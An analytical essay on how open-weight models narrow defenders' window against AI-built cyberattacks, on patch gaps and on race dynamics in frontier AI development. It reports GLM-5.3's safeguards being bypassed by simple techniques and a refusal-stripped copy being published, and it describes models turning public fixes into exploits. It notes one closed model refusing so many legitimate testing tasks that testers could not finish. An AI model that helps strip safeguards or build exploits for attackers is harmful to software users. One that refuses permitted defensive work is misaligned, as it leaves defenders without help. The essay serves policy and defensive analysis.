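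Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The model was far better than its predecessors at turning flaws into working attacks. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the commentator Zvi, cites a test in which it succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview could run code of its choice through 21 of the 41 browser flaws, while no other model could do so through any of them with the same tools.

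According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. That was about 145 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Defenders' advantage in finding flaws may have ended sooner. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June, performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model on targeted tests of flaw detection. If those tests are representative, defenders had only about ten weeks to search for flaws with a tool much better than any the public could download.

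How much time defenders had left to prepare for AI-built attacks depends on which Mythos model GLM-5.3 is compared with. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, at finding known flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. This suggests that defenders had run out of time to prepare for Mythos 5's skill at finding flaws, but still had some before its greater skill at exploitation became downloadable. However, defenders had been preparing for the abilities of an older model, Mythos Preview, since April. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to that model at building attacks too, so the time to prepare for Mythos Preview's abilities had nearly run out for both skills by the end of August.

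Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is a little more reassuring. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a lag of six to seven months puts it at the level leading models had reached before Mythos Preview. But the estimate combines many hacking tests, and an attacker may need only the skills at which GLM-5.3 is strongest, where the lag could be shorter.

Z.ai's safeguards gave defenders little extra time to prepare. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In September Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version that the blogger jyn estimates people can run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. According to jyn, one group soon published a copy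 with the refusals removed.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A repair protects people only after somebody has found the flaw, somebody has fixed it and the users have installed the fix. If these steps take *F*, *R* and *I* days, and the preparation window lasts *W* days, defenders finish in time when

*F* + *R* + *I* ≤ *W*

With *W* at about 145 days, a flaw that took a week to find and a month to fix would leave about 108 days to install the fix. AI has greatly reduced the time needed to find flaws (*F*), but it has helped less with fixing them (*R*) and hardly at all with installing the fixes (*I*).

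Firefox is the best-documented success. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. Some of the bugs Mozilla has described were 15 or 20 years old.

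Mozilla's system runs many copies of a model, each in its own virtual machine, and asks each copy to look for a bug in one file. The model also has to write a test that triggers the bug. This removes most false reports, which had made earlier attempts with weaker models impractical. Staff then discard duplicates, judge how serious each bug is, write a fix, have a colleague review it and get it into a release. More than 100 people contributed code.

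Mozilla had built much of this before it got Mythos Preview. It started with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, found many bugs, and switched models when a better one became available. Zvi argues that defenders in general could have found many more flaws with the public models of early 2026, when attackers could rarely use those models to exploit flaws. Much of the best time to prepare may therefore have been before April, though few organisations used it.

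The April figure overstates how exposed Firefox had been. Mozilla counts a bug as serious if it might be exploitable with enough effort, and doesn't usually check whether it is. An attacker normally has to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla had also redesigned one part of Firefox to block a family of attacks, and found in its logs that Mythos Preview had tried that route many times and failed. Unlike fixes for individual bugs, a redesign like this protects against bugs that nobody has found yet.

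Few organisations can respond as Mozilla did. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but finding them was the fast part. In April, according to Zvi, less than 1% of what Mythos Preview had found had reached the developers concerned and been through repair. Anthropic was having people check reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming small projects. (The checks mostly confirmed the model's judgement: in 89% of 198 cases, the reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity.)

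Anthropic also planned to publish each flaw 135 days after privately reporting it. For a flaw reported on the day of the April announcement, that deadline fell on 20 August, shortly before attackers could download GLM-5.3. A deadline pushes slow maintainers to act, but if a maintainer misses it, anyone can read about a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

Installation is harder still for the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical staff often have to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and that many updates require a shutdown. Most attacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched. jyn thinks the main difficulty is deploying fixes, not writing them. Critical systems may need a technician on site or a carefully staged update, and a repaired version of Linux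 doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. For such a grid, the installation time *I* can be years, and no developer has kept a model closed for that long.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Publishing a software fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study what changed and work out what the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new code of an open-source program like Firefox. With a closed program like Windows, attackers have to work backwards from the finished files, which used to take scarce expertise. The time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap.

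Anthropic measured how well Mythos Preview could exploit this gap. The model built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It built another eight from 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and each of these gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It finished all eight Windows attacks within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. An organisation typically takes seven days to send a Windows update to 90% of its machines, and may not force them to restart until day 11. The attacks would have been ready before any of those machines had the update, though using them in a real campaign would have taken further work.

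In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that attackers no longer need a restricted model to exploit flaws revealed by public security fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given the information that was public when each of six recent versions of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing.

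The $1,000 price is low partly because it excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of that cost, but could share the result with others, who would then pay only for the attacks. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make further attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same spending.

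Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Even so, if a fix waits a full week for the next release, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have a working attack for at least five days before the fix ships. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the public version faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. They do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

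In early 2026, some attackers were already exploiting flaws within a day of their disclosure. Digital Today cites two cases from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These cases don't establish that the attackers used AI, but they show that patching on a schedule of weeks was too slow to stop some attacks.

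The patch gap limits how much a preparation window can help. Defenders who use the window to fix thousands of flaws have to publish thousands of fixes, and attackers can study each fix to exploit the flaw before users install it. An organisation that updates within a day still benefits, but one that updates once a year may be worse off than before, because it has the same flaws and attackers can now find them more easily.

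### How many flaws attackers exploit

A large rise in discovered flaws would be good news if defenders were only fixing flaws that nobody would have exploited. The share of flaws that attackers exploit isn't enough to show whether this is happening, because the total matters too. Suppose researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1% in both years. The number of exploited flaws then doubles from 500 to 1,000. For that number to fall, attackers would have to exploit less than 0.5% of the second year's flaws.

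The number of exploited flaws is only a rough guide to harm. One flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones, and a flaw is counted once whether attackers use it against three companies or three thousand. The latest totals are also probably too low, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

### Open models in defenders' hands

Defenders can download models too. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai used it to search 269 real software projects and found 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, instead of a limited number of organisations chosen by the developers of closed models.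 Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by June, and much important software comes from people outside it.

A defender with a downloaded model also doesn't depend on anyone's permission. An order like June's couldn't have stopped a security team running GLM-5.2 on its own server. Closed models may also refuse work that defenders need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that the testers couldn't finish, while GLM-5.2 refused none. An engineer trying to understand an attack in progress might well prefer GLM-5.2 because it refuses less, which is also why an attacker would prefer it.

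When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

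Delangue and Papadatos have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers who can run a large model and act on its output within hours. A hospital typically has old equipment, a small technical staff and machines it can't switch off whenever it likes. With a free copy of GLM-5.3, the hospital would find more flaws it can't repair. To benefit, it needs money and staff, or suppliers who repair its equipment.

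The volunteers who maintain open-source software are somewhere in between. They have the skill to use an open model, and many were never offered a closed one, but they have little time. Mozilla recalls that until early 2026, AI-written bug reports were mostly a nuisance to such projects, since a stranger could produce a plausible but wrong report in seconds and a maintainer had to spend hours on it. The reports are now much better, and there are far more of them. An open model helps maintainers who use it to write and test fixes, but thousands of strangers using it to find flaws mostly add to the maintainers' backlog.

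Many of the defenders best placed to use a strong open model could probably also qualify for supervised access to a stronger closed one. Restrictions on open models would hurt them mainly if a developer refused them access, a government cut them off, or they were unwilling to send records of a break-in to another company. Hugging Face's experience suggests these losses are serious, but they would affect fewer defenders than the claim that open models protect everyone implies. jyn, who is alarmed by GLM-5.3-flash, also opposes withdrawing Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completely, because that would take away defenders' best tools just as attackers gain theirs.

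### What happens as both sides improve

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, rather than which side a technology favours at one moment. They argued that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, and gave searching for software flaws as one example.

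A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has *n* flaws. Attackers find each with probability *a*, defenders find and repair each with probability *d*, and the two searches are independent. The expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders have missed is

*n* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, attackers will have about 90 flaws they can use because defenders missed them. If both sides improve equally, that number rises to a peak of 250 when each finds 50% of the flaws, then falls to 90 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Better tools for everyone therefore hurt defenders until each side can find half of the flaws, and help them after that.

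A head start lets defenders avoid much of the bad period. If defenders can find 90% of the flaws while attackers can still find only 10%, attackers have just 10 usable flaws. If attackers get the better tool before defenders adopt it, attackers have 810. Project Glasswing was meant to bring about the first situation and prevent the second.

Nobody knows where real software is on this curve. Mozilla says it has not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs, though it is pleased with the trend. Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code, so *n* doesn't only fall. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as programmers make it, which would help.

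The calculation also assumes that a flaw disappears once defenders have found it. On a machine whose owner hasn't installed the fixes, every flaw is still there, and attackers can learn about the published ones without having to find them. Suppose defenders have repaired 900 of the 1,000 flaws and attackers can find 10% by themselves. Attackers then have 10 flaws to use against an updated machine and up to 910 against one without the fixes, compared with 100 if nobody had published any fixes. Mythos Preview could turn fewer than half of the fixes it studied into attacks, so 910 is an upper limit, but the machine without the fixes is still clearly worse off.

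Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore gives reason for optimism about browsers, phones and cloud services, which update themselves, but much less about old industrial equipment. Toner considers a related argument, that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have an older one, and thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. A better model can find a flaw in a water plant's control system months before attackers do, but somebody still has to replace the system.

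### Biology

Software makers can repair a flaw once and send the same fix to every user. A vaccine against a new disease has to be developed, tested in clinical trials and manufactured, and each person needs a separate dose. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. A five-month preparation window, like the one between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, would have ended before anyone received an approved vaccine.

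Defenders in biology also have no finite list of flaws to fix. A vaccine against one virus usually does nothing against an unrelated one, and an attacker can choose which virus to use. Even if better tools on both sides eventually favour defenders in software, they may not in biology unless the defences work against many diseases.

Toner suggests several measures that defenders could take before a capability spreads. They include research on a universal flu vaccine and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, factories that can expand production quickly, better disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Good masks, for example, filter out even viruses that nobody has seen before. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a would-be attacker can't simply buy the genetic material for a dangerous virus. Governments could expand screening and stockpiles much sooner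 than they could develop a universal vaccine, so it makes sense to start with those when nobody knows how soon the capability will spread.

The window for biological threats may be longer than the one for hacking. Toner thinks it had already opened when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices then found no large benefit from AI. Each extra year helps people building vaccine factories. But nobody can safely run the full test that would show how close the window is to closing. Software defenders, by contrast, could watch GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 approach Mythos Preview on public tests.

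## How commoditisation changes the pace of frontier development

If the leading developers advanced twice as fast, hospitals and software makers would have to prepare for twice as many new abilities each year, even if downloadable models stayed the same number of months behind. People favour control by a few developers partly because those developers could slow down, so it matters whether cheap, widely available models speed them up or hold them back.

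Commoditisation could plausibly speed up or slow down frontier development. A company with a long lead can spend three more months on testing and lose few customers, but a company with close competitors would lose more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies responding to a rival's breakthrough with hurried releases, often by cutting short planned safety tests. They all end up spending less on safety than they would like, and none of them gains an advantage from it.

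Cheap substitutes also reduce the reward for research. A developer recovers the cost of training a model by charging more than the model costs to run. If buyers can get something nearly as good for almost nothing, the developer can't charge much more than the running cost, and an expensive training run may not pay for itself. Investment would then fall and the frontier would move more slowly.

### A race in which teams give up safety to win

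*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the first of these mechanisms. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

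In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The other important number, *µ*, measures how much skill counts compared with carelessness. The larger *µ* is, the less often a weak team can beat a strong one by dropping every precaution.

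Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team wins one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

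or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, and with ten teams it is 80%. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety helps it just as much as before. Hostility has a similar effect. If *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams goes from zero to 50%.

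Races become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only the precautions its lead allows. Its safety level is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2. The table applies the formulas to races with *e* = 0.5.

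| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| *µ* = 1, each team knows its own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| *µ* = 1, all capabilities public | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| *µ* = 5, nobody knows any capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *µ* = 5, each team knows its own | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| *µ* = 5, all capabilities public | 10% | 22% | 38% |

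In two situations, adding teams does not necessarily raise the risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, every team takes full precautions as long as *e* × *n* is no larger than *µ*. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But by the time there are ten teams, even a strong team is worried enough about losing to cut corners, and the risk rises to 17%.

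Commoditisation probably changes several of these numbers at once. It adds teams. Shared methods and published weights make developers more alike, which works like a smaller *µ*, and public benchmarks let everyone see who is ahead. These changes all raise the risk, but enmity may fall, which would lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for companies, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if arriving first brings little lasting advantage. A company that can copy the winner within six months has less to lose by coming second. If nobody knows any team's capability and *µ* = 1, going from two teams with an enmity of 1 to five teams with an enmity of 0.4 leaves the chance of disaster at exactly 50%. Enmity is hard to measure, so the model can't be used to determine which change is bigger in practice.

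The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real customers can leave a company whose product causes problems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to competing businesses that bear the cost of accidents, such as travel agencies whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally makes those businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The two models differ in that Tsoy's covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing its customers but has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a pandemic.

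### Speed and a shared danger

Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful the winner is, but not how long the race takes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the speed of the race from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

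Slowing down gives safety research time to reduce the danger. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole race) by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. If a common rule moved all three developers together, the threshold would be 0.25%, because none could take the prize from another and the industry would count the whole danger instead of a third of it.

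| Developers | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size, but even the direction depends partly on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, though the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

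Commoditisation could also make arriving first less valuable. In Gan's model, if *κ* is half as large, three developers spend only 8% of their computing power on research, the race takes 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. In the extreme case, where every developer publishes its findings at once, nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. The open-weight market of 2026 is far from the extreme case, since the leaders publish little about their best models and stay several months ahead. The model also does not capture the effect of low margins, because it leaves out sales to customers and assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever developers earn.

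Developers could agree to go slower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. In the paper's model of two firms that can change speed at any time, the threat of an all-out race later can give both a reason to hold back now. But racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. Slowing down alone achieves less than a common rule. When one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the danger falls by about a quarter as much as it would under the rule.

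People playing a simplified version of such a race behave much as the theorists fear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose the faster, unsafe option, even in the version with the highest private risk. A game is weak evidence about how a board of directors would decide, but the finding that falling behind drives unsafe development is relevant here because cheap competitors put more companies behind.

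### Open models and the reward for training

A post on LessWrong sets out a model of the second mechanism. It has one closed company and *n* identical customers, and ignores the cost of running models. A model that cost *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) a day to each customer. The best open model cost *x* and is free, so a company whose own model cost *y* can charge only for the difference. Over *m* days it earns

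*n* × *m* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))

A better open model cuts this revenue. But the pace of the frontier depends on what the company gains by training a still better model at cost *z*. That gain is *n* × *m* × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)), which doesn't depend on *x*. As long as the open model stays behind the company's existing one, it doesn't affect the decision to upgrade.

An improving open model reduces a company's incentive to upgrade if it is about to overtake the company's current model. Suppose there are a million customers and the company plans for 200 days. The open model is worth $1 a day to each customer, the company's current model $3 and its possible upgrade $6, so the company can charge $2 a day for the current model or $5 for the upgrade. It earns $400 million without the upgrade and $1 billion with it, a gain of $600 million. If the open model improves after 100 days and is then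 worth $4 a day, the company can no longer charge for its current model. It earns $200 million without the upgrade and $700 million with it, a gain of $500 million. An upgrade costing $550 million would be profitable in the first case but not in the second. The author concluded that better open models reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

The same figures also support the opposite view, that a firm facing cheap substitutes must keep advancing to charge anything at all. After day 100, a company with only its old model has no income. One commenter imagined a developer that would rather not advance the frontier as fast as possible. Without open competition, it can live comfortably on its current model. With open models close behind, it has to keep advancing until they catch up and it goes bankrupt. The author answered that a mild dislike of advancing would only reduce the sums,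 and the commenter agreed that the scenario needs a sharper threshold. Bankruptcy looks like such a threshold, because a company may give up $600 million of extra profit for the sake of caution but not its survival.

Other commenters objected to what the model leaves out:

- Publishing a model teaches everyone how to build the next one, so training gets cheaper as well as less profitable.
- Founders tend to believe strongly in their own success, so poor profits may take years to discourage them.
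- A developer that wants the prestige of having the best open model may respond to a rival's release by bringing forward its own.
- A government that thought it was hopelessly behind might start a serious national effort once an open model had brought its researchers close to the frontier, and it would care much less than a company about the lost profit.

The last of these seems to me the hardest to answer within the model, since it replaces profit with a different goal.

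The amount of open competition at the frontier depends on whether developers keep publishing their models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 open models from five developers, including Meta and DeepSeek. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect a later reward, such as learning from the people who adapt their models. Having a hundred more people adapt a model is associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality score of the developer's next model, on a scale where the median model scored 0.17. That is a large effect, but the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models.

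Openness also attracts fewer extra users as models improve. By Jamison and Yu's estimates, the effect falls to zero at a quality score of about 0.43 and is negative above that, perhaps because few people can run the largest models themselves. An open developer therefore has less reason to stay open as it nears the frontier, which would fit Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. If others follow, open models may put the most competitive pressure on mid-ranked companies and relatively little on the leaders.

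### Merging rivals and merging along the supply chain

Whether having fewer companies makes development easier to slow depends partly on which companies merge. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* distinguishes mergers between competitors from mergers between a company and its suppliers or customers. Mergers between competitors reduce racing, so a cautious leader can take its time. If one company takes over the whole supply chain, the pace depends on whether that company is cautious.

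AI Impacts imagines an industry of five companies, none of which has a competitor. One makes the chips, another maintains the operating systems, and the others collect the data, train the base models and fine-tune them. If any one of them became alarmed, it could make progress harder for the other four. It could not stop progress completely, because developers have several ways to improve a model. Competition authorities usually discourage this structure by resisting mergers between rivals and tolerating mergers along the supply chain. That policy is sensible for a technology whose progress is plainly good, but AI Impacts argues that it is backwards for one that might cause a catastrophe.

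Published weights remove one of these five bottlenecks, because a company that adapts models no longer needs the consent of whoever trained them. It still needs chips, so the chip supplier could in principle slow development instead. But a supplier that sells to every side in a race profits from the race and has little reason to slow it.

The largest developers are also moving into other parts of the supply chain. Anthropic has mostly rented data centres that others equipped, but it now plans to buy the chips itself in some cases, according to the prospectus for its public share offering (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It still depends on other companies for sales, with nearly half its revenue coming through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Those three companies could slow Anthropic down,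 but they also compete with it for customers, so their motives for doing so would be hard to trust.

### Prices, profits and spending in 2026

Spending on frontier AI has risen while the price of any given level of ability has fallen. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* shows that investors misjudged this in January 2025. They thought cheap models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier, lost 17% of its market value in days. The same paper reports that Nvidia's revenue rose to $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, from $44 billion a year earlier.

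One reason is that people used far more AI as it got cheaper. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23% as cheaper models took a larger share, but traffic to those closed models still grew almost fortyfold.

Leading developers also could still charge more for being ahead. When Kimi K3 came out in July at $15 per million output tokens, Claude Fable 5 cost $50 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, while the weaker GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. The LessWrong model predicts this ordering, since customers pay for how much better an AI model is than its free substitute.

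Anthropic's accounts don't show the low margins that would discourage research. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nolan reports an operating loss of $693 million, but excluding share-based pay and donated assets, the company made a profit of about $1.6 billion. On that basis, its margin improved from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. The headline net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents in late 2025.

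One company's success doesn't show that the whole industry is doing well, and weaker developers may be under financial pressure. In the days around K3's release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while contracts tracking the expected value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. The financial-markets paper suggests that the hardest-hit companies sold products much like Moonshot's and had no cloud business or large customer base to fall back on. Chip shares were falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating in the same week, so K3 may account for only part of the losses. If commoditisation does hurt weaker developers more, low margins would slow the followers before the leaders.

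Anthropic's capital spending was $482 million in the first half of the year, but this greatly understates its investment because it rents most of its computing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a September draft of the prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments. Tully counts $630 billion in the October filing, and Zvi Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These are contract totals, so they are not comparable with a single year's revenue.

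Releases have also come quickly. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a leading index. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so K3 can only have affected when Opus 5 was released. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models until a rival releases one, though no public evidence confirms this. Frequent releases may therefore show that competition shortens the time between training and sale, which matters for safety testing, but they don't necessarily show that the underlying research has sped up.

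This evidence doesn't establish what would have happened without open-weight competition. The leading developers might have charged more and spent the extra profit on larger training runs, or they might have felt safe enough to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have competed with one another. Investors are also paying more for the companies' expected future than for their current margins. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it automates AI research, and that it won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. A company that believed this would spend heavily whether or not Kimi K3 existed.

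Investors seem to think that openness matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, but this could have many explanations, from different patterns of investment to different fears of catastrophe. A more useful test would compare developers' research spending on skills where open models are close behind, such as coding, with their spending on skills where open models are far behind. If cheap substitutes discourage research, developers should be spending relatively less on coding. Their prominent coding products suggest that they aren't, although coding is also where much of the demand is, and it helps developers automate their own work.

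The low-margin mechanism could still take hold if demand growth stalls, but probably slowly. About 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in contracts for computing power can't be cancelled. If customers moved to cheaper models next year, Anthropic would still have to pay for that computing power, and training a better model would be one of the few ways to earn the money back.

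## Policies that try to reduce both risks

Most serious proposals fall between closing every strong model, which would leave a few companies and governments in charge of the technology, and publishing every one, which would give attackers copies that nobody can take back. Readers can compare these proposals by asking whether a measure still works once many parties have the model, who gains power from it, and how much it burdens honest users.

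### Nonproliferation and resilience

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that governments treat advanced AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track high-end chips, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and make sure developers build in safeguards against helping terrorists.

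Publishing a model's weights makes much of this strategy ineffective. Protection against theft no longer matters when anyone can download the model, and users can remove its safeguards, so only the control of chips is left. The strategy also gives a lot of power to governments and the few developers they trust. How much honest users lose depends on how generously those developers share their models.

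Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), recommend resilience instead. They want governments to assume that capable models will spread and to work on limiting the damage. They doubt that nonproliferation can keep working as training gets cheaper, and they think it makes society more fragile by leaving everyone dependent on a few models. Much of the protection they favour is outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

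Resilience does well on all three counts because it works however many people have the model, needs no gatekeeper, and mostly costs public money. Its drawback is that it is slow to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, partly because organisations are slow to adopt it, but slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves, as delays in installing software fixes show.

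Resilience is a reasonable main strategy against hacking, but a weaker one against new viruses, because vaccines take much longer to deliver than software fixes. Helen Toner's adaptation buffer combines resilience with restriction by temporarily holding back new models to give defenders time.

### Open release only behind the frontier

Some developers compromise by publishing only models that are weaker than the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this an unspoken consensus and argues against it. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched the stronger GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems.

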